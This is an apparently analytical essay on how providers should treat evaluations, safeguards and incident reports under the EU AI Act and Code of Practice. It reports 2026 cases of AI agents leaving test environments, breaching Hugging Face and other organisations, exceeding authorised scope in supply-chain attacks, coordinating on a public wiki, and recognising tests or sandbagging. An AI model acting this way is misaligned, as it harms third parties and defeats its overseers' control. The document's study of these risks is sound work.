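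A small number of runs can be enough to answer a question when nearly all of them have the same result. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. The one-sided lower bounds on their success rates are about 78% and 76%. An infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra, but counting that run as a failure only lowers its bound to about 66%.

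These intervals measure only chance variation between runs on the same simulation, not differences between networks, so a thousand runs on Zero Energy would still leave a provider unsure about a hospital with other software.

### Safeguards, risk tiers and safety margins

AISI ran Zero Energy with the models' safeguards disabled, as is normal for a capability test. OpenAI explains that in an earlier test, AISI switched off the classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, so that it could measure underlying capability. Such a result supports the first link but gives no evidence about the fourth. If anyone can download a model's weights, the result also comes close to measuring what users will get, because they can remove most safeguards themselves.

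A provider that hosts its own model needs to test the safeguards separately. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of a set of jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a model into giving forbidden help with hacking. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. About one attempt in twelve still got past Astra's refusals, though OpenAI has further filters and monitoring behind them. If a Model Report relies on safeguards, a rise in the share of jailbreaks that succeed after release would be more serious than another high capability score.

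The next check is how close the result comes to a risk tier. Here the provider should compare the test with the exact words of the tier. OpenAI's "Critical" level for hacking has two alternative conditions:

- The model can find previously unknown flaws and turn them into working attacks, at all levels of severity and without human intervention, in "many hardened real-world critical systems".
- The model can devise and carry out new kinds of attack from start to finish against hardened targets, "given only a high level desired goal".

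The Last Ones is a weakly defended network, so even ten successes out of ten would show little about either condition. Success on Zero Energy comes much closer to showing the second, because AISI gave the models only an objective and they developed new techniques to reach it. But success on one simulated network with some protections turned off does not show that a model can succeed against hardened targets in general, so a company could fairly say that the result puts its model near the tier but does not prove that the model has reached it.

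The safety margin is supposed to account for this uncertainty. Measure 4.1 requires signatories to allow for errors in their assessments (such as weak elicitation), improvements in the model after testing, and people circumventing safeguards. They must also consider how accurate similar assessments have been in the past.

Suppose a provider's tier begins where a model completes The Last Ones in at least half of its runs. A model that succeeds in 3 of 10 runs seems to be below the tier, but the interval around its success rate extends to 60%, so the test can't establish that it is. If the provider has set a margin of 20 percentage points, it treats any measured rate of 30% or more as having reached the tier, including this model's. A provider with no margin would have to argue that the model is below the tier because its measured rate is 30%, even though its true rate may be 50% or higher.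 A provider that uses a margin should not count the same uncertainty twice by applying a margin for sampling error to the upper end of an interval that already includes that error.

The Code gives no figure for how large the margin should be, but past assessments suggest that it should be generous. According to Engadget, AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. That prediction was wrong even though AISI's specialists had designed the test themselves, so a provider should not assume that its own model will stay just below a tier until the next scheduled assessment.

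### Independent replication

The last check is whether someone else gets the same result. The Code normally requires qualified outside evaluators, as well as the provider's own staff, to test a model. The provider must not control these evaluators, and they must not depend on it financially.

Repeating the same test helps catch sampling error and careless scoring, but it would reproduce a fault like the one in AISI's router. A different method gives a better check. For *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the evaluation company Irregular tested the model on real software and hardware without planting any flaws. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol at the easy, medium and hard levels, and it found and exploited several previously unknown flaws that Sol had missed, some of them in widely used software. Most medium and hard challenges remained unsolved, and neither model solved any at the top level. These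 findings confirm that Astra is much better at hacking than Sol, but they give less support to the claim that it can reliably break into well-protected systems.

A provider should not delay its report to wait for replication. A second laboratory may need weeks, and the provider's own reasonable grounds are enough under the Code. If the first test was sound and the possible harm is grave, the provider can report the result and say that outside evaluators have not yet confirmed it.

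### The simulated supply-chain attacks

AISI's September 2026 finding on GPT-6 Astra concerned the model's behaviour more than its ability. The institute gave the model a security task in a simulation and told it which systems were in scope. In some runs the model went outside that scope and carried out a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on). Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that this happened in 29.2% of runs with Astra, 6.3% with GPT-5.6 Sol and none with GPT-5.5.

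The gap is unlikely to be due to chance. If AISI ran both models equally often, the smallest sample that produces these two percentages is 48 runs each, with 14 attacks by one model and 3 by the other. The Wilson intervals would then be about 18% to 43% and 2% to 17%. These do not overlap, and a larger sample would separate them further.

The result's validity is less clear. Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even in runs where it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A badly designed reply could explain part of the behaviour, but the model still occasionally completed an attack when AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope. The classifiers were off, and AISI notes that OpenAI's standard safeguards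 should block this behaviour.

So the finding is good evidence for the second link in the chain and weak evidence for the fourth. If a provider had told the AI Office that its model stays within the limits users set, it would have to reconsider that statement. If it had instead disclosed the tendency and relied on monitoring to contain it, it would mainly need to check that the monitoring works.

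### A biology trial with an ambiguous result

Even well-run tests sometimes give no clear answer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. One group could use AI models and the other only the internet. Participants attempted a series of laboratory tasks relevant to work with viruses. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% in the internet group.

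This trial would not support a provider's claim that AI gives beginners no help with dangerous biology, because so few people finished in either group that the researchers could easily have missed a doubling of the completion rate. The AI group also did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the success rate by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The true effect could be anything from cutting the success rate by about a quarter to multiplying it by more than two and a half.

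The trial is not a strong reason for concern either, because an interval that includes "no effect" gives a provider little to report. The participants used models available in the summer of 2025, so any reassurance the trial offered then is much weaker for models released more than a year later. A provider could use the trial as a starting point for a new one, but should not use it as the main support for a claim that its current model is safe.

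### "Cannot rule out" and positive evidence

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the basis as a few days of internal evaluations, together with expert assessments. On 18 August OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) referred to "preliminary evidence" that the model may meet the threshold. On 1 September the company said it now believed that Astra met it.

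Intervals help to show how the standards in these statements differ. A provider cannot rule out a tier if the upper end of the interval is above the success rate at which the tier begins, and it has positive evidence that the model has reached the tier if the lower end is also above that rate. The earlier result of 3 in 10 has an interval of 11% to 60%. If the tier begins at 50%, the provider can't rule it out but has no positive evidence that the model has reached it. If the tier begins at 10%, the same result is positive evidence.

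A provider can be unable to rule out a tier simply because it has done very little testing. If a model succeeds in none of ten runs, the provider still cannot rule out a tier that begins at 20%, because the upper bound on the model's success rate is 26%. Anyone told that a provider "cannot rule out" a tier should therefore ask whether the model came close to it or was not tested properly.

OpenAI's model had come close, and by September the company had evidence beyond test scores. Expert testers had set Astra to work on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It found previously unknown flaws in both and combined them into working attacks. In the new test set, it also found and used two unknown flaws that were not part of the exercise. These findings are positive evidence of the kind of ability that the first condition describes. Whether a browser and an operating system count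 as "many" critical systems is a matter of judgement, and given that doubt, OpenAI chose the higher level.

A provider can also apply both standards to the same model. Anthropic divides its threshold for chemical and biological weapons into CB-1, which concerns help with known weapons, and CB-2, which concerns novel ones. A provider could adopt the CB-1 safeguards because it cannot rule out that the model has reached CB-1, while holding that the evidence does not show it has reached CB-2. A notice should therefore name the threshold and the standard that the provider applied to it, because mentioning only "biological risk" would hide the distinction.

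### Precautionary classifications

It is debatable whether a provider has strong reason to believe that a risk may materialise merely because it has classified a model at a higher level as a precaution.

One answer is that a finding can give strong reason to believe a risk may materialise even without positive evidence. On 7 August, OpenAI was already tightening security, pausing internal work that did not meet the new requirements, and planning tests with government agencies. This reaction suggests that the finding mattered, as it would if a drug sponsor changed its trial. A regulator that insisted on positive evidence would have heard nothing for another 25 days, until September, while OpenAI's staff were working with the model. The wording of the strong-reason clause also supports this answer, because it required only that a risk "might" materialise.

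The other answer is that a precaution shows how careful a company is, not how dangerous its model is. The classification may rest on limited testing. It may also reflect a test that has become too easy. AISI warned in April that tests on undefended networks would soon no longer distinguish between the most capable models. And if every precautionary classification triggered a duty to warn, a company could avoid the duty by delaying the classification, along with the safeguards that come with it. Those safeguards might even leave the overall risk lower than before.

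The second answer seems right about the label, and the first seems right about the evidence that usually lies behind it. The regulator should look at what changed. If new results raised the provider's estimate of what the model can do, as in August, they are a strong reason to believe that the capability may exist, whatever the provider calls its decision. If only the provider's caution changed, the classification adds no evidence of danger.

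The distinction matters less than it may seem for a model already on the market. A provider that stated in its Model Report that the model is below a tier can no longer rely on that statement once it cannot rule the tier out, even if the only reason is that the old tests turned out to be too easy. Astra was not on the market in August, so there was no published argument for its safety that could be undermined. Outsiders also had no access to it, which weakened the third link, but only for human attackers, because OpenAI's unreleased models had reached Hugging Face by themselves the month before.

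### When models recognise a test

Some models can detect that they are being tested. AISI placed an AI agent in a sealed environment on its research platform to see what the agent could find out. Despite AISI's countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, as well as one of the human operators. A model with this information could behave well only during the test, or deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous skills, which researchers call sandbagging.

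This weakens reassuring results, as a simple calculation shows. If a model breaks the rules in 30% of runs when it takes the situation to be real, and it takes a ten-run test to be real, its chance of behaving well in every run is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. A model that never breaks the rules would pass every time, so ten clean runs are about 35 times as likely from the safe model as from the unsafe one, which is strong evidence of safety.

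Now suppose that the unsafe model recognises the test in 80% of runs and follows the rules whenever it does. It then breaks the rules in only 6% of runs, so the chance of ten clean runs rises to 0.94¹⁰, or about 54%. The safe model is now less than twice as likely as the unsafe one to produce a clean record. If the unsafe model recognises the test every time, a clean record is no evidence of safety, and further runs of the same test would not help.

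Two sets of results on GPT-6 Astra suggest that this is a practical problem. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built "honeypot" tests, which tempt a model to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving a very hard task. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests and Astra never did. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that, by OpenAI's figures, Sol also went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. Yet in AISI's simulation, Astra went out of scope more often than Sol.

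Awareness of the test is one possible explanation. Another is that OpenAI had trained Astra out of the behaviour seen at Hugging Face, and that AISI's simulation gave it a different opportunity to misbehave. The tests may also measure different things. Whichever explanation is right, a provider that had seen only the honeypot results would have been too confident. AISI concluded that evaluators need to find new kinds of failure as well as those already seen in earlier models, and called this "an urgent and open technical question".

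A model's recognition that it is being tested can distort alarming results too. If it realises it is in a simulation, it might attack freely because it has concluded that nobody can get hurt. AISI names simulation awareness as the main limitation of its supply-chain finding, but considers it possible that the model would attempt the same thing outside a simulation. Successful capability tests are the least affected, because a model cannot fake breaking into a network, although it can pretend to lack the skill.

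A provider can look in a model's written reasoning for signs that it is aware of being tested, and compare the runs that contain them with the rest. This works only if the reasoning is a faithful record, and OpenAI says that developers need ways to audit a model's alignment beyond reading its reasoning. Records of ordinary use also help because they contain fewer cues that could make a model suspect a test, although they rarely include the extreme situations evaluators want to see.

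Under the Code, evaluators must use methods that minimise deception by the model during testing. A model's awareness that it is being tested can also be grounds for updating its Model Report, because it undermines the external validity of earlier results. For example, a provider that discovers in October that its model can recognise the tests it passed in March may have to update the report, even if the model has not misbehaved and its test scores have not changed.

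## Judging incidents and near misses as evidence of risk

Incidents show what a model has done to people or systems in the real world, whereas evaluations show how it behaves in tests. After an incident, a provider has to decide whether it must report the event and, separately, whether the event shows that something worse may follow. For example, if a patient dies because of a rare model error that the provider had predicted and disclosed, the provider must report the death but has learned little about future risk. By contrast, if an agent (a program in which a model acts on its own over many steps) leaves its test environment and only reads a few public web pages, the provider may have nothing to report because nobody was harmed, but it has learned that its containment does not work.

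### The harms that make an incident reportable

The *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* of September 2025 explains how the Commission interprets the four harms in Article 3(49). It covers Article 73's reporting duty for high-risk AI systems and expressly excludes general-purpose models with systemic risk. The final version may also differ. But providers of those models have to apply the same definition, and the AI Office would need a good reason to interpret it differently.

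Serious harm to health includes any condition that puts someone in hospital or keeps them there longer. In the hospital case, one patient having to stay longer because the hospital has lost its records is enough, even if nobody dies.

Disruption of critical infrastructure must be both serious and irreversible to count. A disruption is serious if, for example, it might threaten lives. The Commission's examples of irreversible disruption include destroying specialised equipment that is not readily available and losing essential records, such as patient data, that nobody can reliably restore. The disruption in the hospital case probably counts if the attackers wipe both the records and the backups, but probably not if the hospital restores everything from backups two days later, even if patients suffered in the meantime.

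The Commission reads the fundamental-rights category narrowly. Article 3(49) does not require these infringements to be serious, but under the draft a provider would report only those that significantly interfere with people's rights "on a large scale". A recruitment tool rejecting candidates because of their ethnicity would qualify.

Damage to property is serious if the owner can no longer use it for its intended purpose. The draft is confusing because the cost of repair should not be decisive, yet the damage should exceed 5% of the purchase price. The 5% threshold is easier to apply to a machine than to a website, which may never have had a purchase price.

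*AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* points out that the legislators seem to have defined a serious incident as a risk that has materialised rather than a possible outcome. The Commission's draft gives four objectives for the reporting duty, one of which is an "early warning system" that reveals harmful patterns. This objective favours reporting doubtful cases. But the Commission also values limiting the duty to serious incidents, because this filters out reports that no authority needs to act on.

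A cybersecurity breach is not one of the four harms in the Act. Measure 9.3 of the Code adds the "serious cybersecurity breach", so a signatory has committed to report one even if nothing else follows from it. The Commission's guidelines for model providers also count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) points out that the guidelines are not binding. A provider that has not signed the Code can therefore argue that it must report a breach only if the breach leads to one of the four harms.

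The clearest example of a cybersecurity breach is the theft of a provider's own model weights, but the category probably also covers a model breaking into someone else's network. Under Measure 9.3, the provider considers whether its model caused the breach, which would be an odd thing to consider if the category covered only attacks on the provider. The Code does not explain how serious a breach has to be. NIS2 may be a reasonable guide, since its test is whether an incident could cause severe disruption to the organisation or considerable damage to others.

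### Linking the harm to the model

Under the draft guidance, an incident causes a harm if, without the incident, the harm "in its concrete form" would not, or would probably not, have occurred. The cause can be indirect. In one of the Commission's examples, an AI system analyses a medical image wrongly, a doctor relies on the analysis, and the treatment harms the patient.

The words "in its concrete form" mean that the provider has to consider whether this attack, on this hospital and in this way, would have happened without the model. If the attacker used code that the model wrote, it probably would not have. A provider cannot avoid this question by pointing out that criminals attacked hospitals long before they had AI. Before reporting, the provider does not have to establish whether AI has increased the total number of attacks on hospitals, which is a much harder question.

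The draft limits causation to cases where people use a system for its intended purpose or misuse it in a reasonably foreseeable way. This limit gives the provider of a general-purpose model little protection, because such a model has no single intended purpose and a provider that tests its model for hacking can hardly claim not to have foreseen hacking.

The draft is weaker where several systems act together. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) criticises it for assuming that one system fails on one occasion. Its example is pricing algorithms in the German fuel market that reacted to each other and pushed up prices without anyone coordinating them. If agents from two companies caused harm in this way, each company could claim that the harm would have occurred without its agents.

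A similar problem arises when hundreds of agents run on one company's models. Removing any one agent would not have prevented the harm, so no single agent seems to be the cause. It is sensible to apply the test to the model instead, because the agents would not have existed without it. When two companies' models are involved, the Code's lower standard helps, because a signatory needs only to "suspect with reasonable likelihood" that its model was a cause.

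That lower standard applies to the cause, not to the harm. Measure 9.3 does not settle what a provider should do if it knows that its agents reached someone's server but not whether they damaged anything there. Under the draft guidance, a provider that cannot yet tell whether a disruption is irreversible should send an initial report. The same approach would make sense for possible damage that the provider is still investigating.

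### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents left an internal hacking test and compromised part of Hugging Face's infrastructure. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), two OpenAI models generated more than 700 agents that joined the attack. OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

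OpenAI briefed the Commission before disclosing the breach publicly. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* says that OpenAI also reported the breach to the AI Office.

Under the Act alone, the case for a duty to report is weak. Fischer and Presta note that the attack led to no death, injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights or serious harm to property. The fundamental-rights category might have applied if the agents had exposed the personal data of many Europeans, but they write that most of the attacks reported this year exposed no such data.

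The Code changes the result because OpenAI has signed it and the agents completed a break-in. The breach was serious because hundreds of agents broke into a platform that many other AI developers rely on, and they could have done considerable damage there. OpenAI could have argued otherwise, since the agents were apparently after the answers to a test and not trying to harm anyone, but it was right to report the breach, whatever the Act alone would have required.

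### The wiki used as a message board

Between 11 May and 2 July 2026, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used DseWiki, a German site for programmers, to communicate with each other. They stored results and exchanged links and answers, and some also tried to get round their own restrictions and exploit weaknesses in the site. Four cybersecurity researchers attributed 14,666 edits on 4,584 pages to 3,103 agents, according to Swissinfo's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI*. Other accounts, such as The Star's *EU probing OpenAI agents' takeover of German site* (2026), give a figure of about 18,000 messages, so anyone quoting a figure should say whether it counts edits or messages.

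It is not entirely clear whether OpenAI reported the wiki incident. On 7 September, when asked about the wiki, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI, but he would not disclose when. Eleven days later, Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported the wiki incident. Regnier, as quoted, did not name the incident the report covered, so he may have meant an earlier one. Alternatively, Euractiv may have meant that OpenAI reported nothing until the researchers had published. It seems more likely that OpenAI did report the wiki incident, because Regnier was answering a question about it. But the report is a poor precedent because its date and legal basis are uncertain, and perhaps its subject is too.

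Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, finds that the episode fits none of the harms in Article 3(49). Only property harm comes close, because programmers may no longer be able to use a wiki for its intended purpose if agents have altered thousands of its pages. However, the site was dormant, and a wiki's owner can usually restore earlier versions.

The cybersecurity category does not fit much better. Anyone may edit DseWiki, so the agents did not need to break in to post messages. Their attempts to exploit the site's weaknesses would matter if they had succeeded, but there is no published evidence that they did. OpenAI therefore probably had no duty to file an incident report. But it may have had a duty to update a Model Report if it had claimed there that its agents follow their instructions or that its monitoring would detect when they did not.

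The filing also does not show that OpenAI believed it had to report. Act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* says the Commission's published template for incidents with general-purpose models makes clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Hennis suggests that OpenAI had just promised to disclose more, and that reading the Act narrowly would have looked bad after that promise.

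### RubyGems

RubyGems is an online registry where programmers download software packages. In September 2026 independent researchers published evidence that OpenAI agents had targeted it in May and had tried, among other things, to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it had been unable to confirm the claim about the flaw. A Commission spokesman told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had not sent a formal incident report.

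*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) describes this as a failure to send a report that the Act required. Euractiv's headline suggests the same, but according to its article, the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident has to be. The spokesman confirmed that no report had arrived, but this does not establish that OpenAI had to send one.

One argument that OpenAI should have reported is that many companies build their products from packages in such registries, so one successful attack could have spread to all of them. Another is that a signatory does not have to confirm its model's role, because a reasonably likely suspicion is enough.

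But that standard helps only when harm has occurred and its cause is in doubt. At RubyGems, nobody has shown that the agents got in or damaged anything. An unsuccessful attempt is at most a near miss, so on the published facts OpenAI probably did not have to file an incident report. That conclusion would change if OpenAI found evidence in its logs that the attempt had worked. OpenAI has those logs and the researchers do not, so its statement that it could not confirm the claim is less reassuring than a statement that it had checked and found the claim false.

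### Anthropic's three breaches

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that three of its Claude models had breached real organisations during hacking evaluations. According to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), a configuration mistake had left test environments connected to the internet when they should have been isolated. Anthropic, like OpenAI, told the Commission first. The Indian Express reported that Commission officials described that contact as bilateral and expected more information from the companies, so it is unclear whether Anthropic had filed a formal report by then.

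These were completed breaches, and Anthropic, a signatory, had itself traced them to its models, which leaves little room to dispute the cause. A mistake by the people who set up the tests would not exclude the breaches from Article 3(49), which covers any "incident or malfunctioning". The draft guidance also includes "unexpected system behaviour" among its examples.

A better objection to reporting is that the incidents may not have been serious enough. The Code does not require a signatory to report every unauthorised login, and a model that looks around a small company's server and leaves has done much less than 700 agents acting together. Anthropic would need to assess each of the three incidents separately. But three organisations were affected, and Anthropic could not be sure at first what its models had done there, so the case for a formal report seems strong.

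### What the Commission had decided by December 2026

The Commission has published no finding that settles any of these cases. It gained the power to investigate and fine model providers only on 2 August 2026, after all four episodes, although the providers' duties had applied for a year (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). In October it emerged that the AI Office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about Hugging Face and the three Claude breaches. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews article, the Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. That judgement did not settle whether either company had been required to submit a report.

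Remarks by Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, suggest that this was not yet a formal investigation in early November, although both Euronews and Fischer and Presta call it an investigation. She told journalists in Lisbon that the AI Office had just sent the two companies further questions, including how many incidents there had been and which of them had happened in Europe. She said that requests for information always come first and that investigations were also possible. On 24 November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) still described the Commission as questioning the companies.

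When the journalists asked whether the companies had reported their incidents as the Act requires, Virkkunen said they had. She also said the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. Her answer was too general to clear OpenAI over RubyGems, but the Commission would find it awkward to argue later that it had always considered the missing report an obvious breach.

### Incidents that involve only unreleased models

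Herbosch and Bastians argue that the Hugging Face breach was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta cite Herbosch and Bastians' article when they write that the Act's definition arguably does not cover the breach. Both statements can be true if the duty to report depended on the Code's cybersecurity category and not on the four harms alone. On that view, OpenAI had to report because of several circumstances that might be absent in future incidents.

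One is that OpenAI had signed the Code. Meta has not, and Virkkunen has named it among the companies whose agents got out of control, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. If a Meta model had broken into Hugging Face in the same way, Meta could have relied on the Act's narrower list. Another is that the agents got in. If they had only tried, there would have been no breach to report.

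The hardest question is which models took part. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, quotes OpenAI's finding that an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role" in the breach. That wording implies at least one other model had a smaller role. If that other model was on the EU market, OpenAI was clearly its provider and had to report what the model had done. If only unreleased models had taken part, OpenAI could have argued that the Act did not apply to them.

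The same question arises for Anthropic. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) named the models as Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model. The argument about unreleased models fails for any breach by a model that was already on the EU market at the time, though it may still hold for a breach by the internal model.

The Commission rejects the argument, but it has given different reasons:

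- It told Soares that the duties to assess and mitigate systemic risk apply "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement".
- A Commission official said, according to Punto Informatico, that it would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act becomes applicable if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.
- Regnier said that the Commission can enforce the Act from the testing phase if a provider suffers "a loss of control that affects the EU's internal market", as The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* reports.

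Under the first of these statements, a provider has duties before anything goes wrong. Under the other two, the Act seems to start applying because something has gone wrong, a rule that is hard to find in the text. The duties belong to a "provider", a company that places a model on the market by supplying it for others to distribute or use. An agent that breaks into a company's server has affected the market, but nobody has supplied the agent to anyone. The Commission may have in mind the definition of systemic risk, which refers to effects on the market, but that definition doesn't determine when a company becomes a provider.

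Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the Act, say the current rules do "not apply to the research, testing or development phase". Legal scholar Gianmarco Gori told Soares that there is no clear consensus, because the legislators built the Act around concepts such as "placing on the market".

Both sides can cite Recital 97, in the Act's preamble. It says that the duties of model providers should apply once a model is on the market. It also exempts models that a company uses only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. But it adds that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations", given the harm they could do. A court could read "always" as removing the exemption for internal use, or as removing the condition that the model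 must be on the market. The second reading would go further than a preamble normally can, since a recital helps to interpret the articles but cannot override them.

Herbosch and Bastians' conclusion therefore seems right about the Act alone, at least as a warning. A company that has never sold a model in the EU, and whose research model breaks into a European firm, would have a serious argument that it has nothing to report. The argument is weaker for a company that already sells similar models there, because Article 55(1)(b) covers risks from "the development" of models, and a break-in by a research model is also evidence about the models the company sells. It is weakest for signatories of the Code, which applies to a model's whole life. None of the companies seems to have relied on this argument when deciding whether to talk to the Commission.

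### Near misses in the final Code

The first draft of the Code required signatories to set up processes for reporting near misses, but the second only encouraged them to do so. The final Code has no separate report for near misses, and signatories deal with them under other parts of the Code.

Hennis identifies three measures that refer to near misses. A signatory uses information about near misses to identify systemic risks (Measure 2.1), and near misses can give it grounds to reassess its safety framework (Measure 1.3) or update a Model Report (Measure 7.6). Hennis overlooks Measure 9.2, under which a report about a serious incident includes any patterns from the signatory's monitoring that may be connected with the incident, such as data on near misses.

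As a result, the AI Office may learn about near misses only after a serious accident. Suppose a provider records 40 occasions in a year on which its agents tried to leave their test environment and monitoring stopped them. If none of these attempts undermines its Model Report, the provider doesn't have to tell the AI Office about them. If the 41st attempt succeeds and causes serious harm, the provider has to hand over its data on the first 40. By then the AI Office can use the data to help explain the accident, but not to help prevent it.

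The final Code also relies on providers to notice near misses. Hennis points out that Measure 3.5 lists monitoring public forums among the methods a signatory may use after release. Someone watching public forums for traces of AI agents could have found thousands on DseWiki. But the method is optional, and it was four outside researchers who published the evidence.

### What near misses prove

People who investigate accidents value near misses because they are much more common than accidents and often have the same causes. The OECD calls an event involving AI a "hazard" if it could cause harm and an "incident" if it does. A near miss is more specific evidence than a capability test because it shows the model's behaviour, its access to a real target and the failure of at least one safeguard. How much it proves depends on how often it has happened, what prevented the harm, and whether other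 companies' models have done the same.

Repetition is hard to measure. On DseWiki, 3,103 agents made 14,666 edits, an average of fewer than five each, so one faulty agent cannot explain what happened. But the agents' decisions were not independent, because the agents could read each other's messages, and one that found a busy message board was probably more likely to use it. For estimating how often such incidents happen, DseWiki is therefore closer to one event than to thousands.

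Besides the episodes involving DseWiki, RubyGems, Hugging Face and the three organisations in the Anthropic case, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics, and Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, as Fischer and Presta report. That makes ten episodes if each affected organisation counts once. None is known to have killed anyone or irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure.

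A provider should not cite the absence of serious harm so far as proof that the risk is low. As with ten failed test runs, zero serious harms in ten episodes is compatible with a true chance of up to about 26% per episode. Even if the chance were only 5%, the probability of at least one serious harm in another twenty episodes would be about 64%. These figures are rough, because the episodes were not independent and the models keep changing.

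The ten episodes are also only the ones that became public. Virkkunen complained that companies do not always know what their own agents are doing. A rise in reports may therefore mean that companies are looking harder. In September, OpenAI announced a new internal framework to speed up its reporting, which should produce more reports even if its models behave no worse than before.

The reason harm was avoided matters more than the number of incidents. If monitoring catches an agent within minutes and shuts it down, the safeguard has worked, and a provider that relied on monitoring in its Model Report can fairly cite the event in its favour. If nothing serious happened only because the target was a dormant wiki, the provider was lucky. The activity on DseWiki went on for more than seven weeks, so OpenAI either didn't notice it or didn't stop it. According to Hennis, Reuters reported that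 the company's leadership had known about the episode for weeks before mentioning it publicly.

A provider should then count the barriers that were left. Suppose it relies on an isolated test environment, instructions telling agents to stay inside it, and staff who monitor what they do. If each barrier fails once in 100 tests and the failures are independent, all three will fail together once in a million tests. If the provider then records a case in which all three failed, it is far more likely that the barriers tend to fail together than that the provider was extraordinarily unlucky. A capable, persistent model may ignore its instructions, look for a way out of the environment and avoid attention, all to finish its task. The provider should therefore revise its risk estimate for the three barriers together, even if it repairs the one that failed first.

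A configuration mistake had already removed the isolation in Anthropic's three breaches, so they are weak evidence that Claude models can break out of a sound test environment. They are better evidence of how the models behave without containment, since the models attacked real organisations. Correcting the configuration restores the isolation but does not address that behaviour. If the same kind of breach happens again after a provider has announced a fix, the evidence becomes much stronger, because it shows that the provider had misunderstood the cause.

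Similar failures in other companies' models help show whether a problem comes from one company's carelessness or from the technology. A Reuters report carried by Euronext in August describes tests in which AISI gave agents from Anthropic and OpenAI a fictional hacking scenario. AISI ran the scenario 122 times and found 19 unsanctioned actions, some directed at real people and organisations. All 19 occurred in 10 of the runs, so the failure rate is better measured as 10 in 122 runs, or about 8%, with a Wilson interval from roughly 4.5% to 14%. Anthropic's agent took 17 of the 19 actions, but this does not show that it was more dangerous than OpenAI's, because a few bad runs can produce many actions and AISI may not have run the two agents equally often.

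Similar events have now occurred at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a government institute, so a single company's mistake is no longer a good explanation. The common cause may be that the companies train their models in broadly similar ways and reward them for completing tasks. A fourth company should treat these events as evidence about its own models even if it has had no incident. Measure 7.6 also covers events involving similar models, so a signatory that claimed in its Model Report that its agents respect the limits of a test should check that claim against what happened elsewhere.

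Nearly all of these episodes happened during testing, often in hacking exercises in which the developers had told the models to attack something and had relaxed the models' safeguards. They are therefore weak evidence that a model will attack third parties during routine work, such as helping a customer with a spreadsheet, but much stronger evidence about agents that work unsupervised for days on hard tasks with internet access, because those conditions closely resemble the tests. A provider that plans to sell such agents should give near misses in its own laboratory almost as much weight as incidents after release.

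## Where to set the threshold between early warning and false alarm

Tests and incidents rarely prove that a danger is real, so a provider has to decide how probable the danger must be before it tells the AI Office. Neither the AI Act nor the Code gives a figure, but a provider can use decision theory to work one out in a simple way.

### The decision rule

A provider can make two mistakes. It can send a false alarm, which costs C, or it can stay silent about a real danger, which costs L. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real. If the provider notifies, its expected cost from a mistake is (1 − p) × C. If it stays silent, its expected cost is p × L. Notifying is cheaper when (1 − p) × C is less than p × L, which gives the rule:

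- notify when p > C ÷ (C + L)

If a missed warning is 20 times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold is a probability of 1 in 21, or about 5%. If it is only 4 times as harmful, the threshold is 1 in 5, or 20%. Only the ratio matters, which helps because nobody can measure the harm of either mistake exactly.

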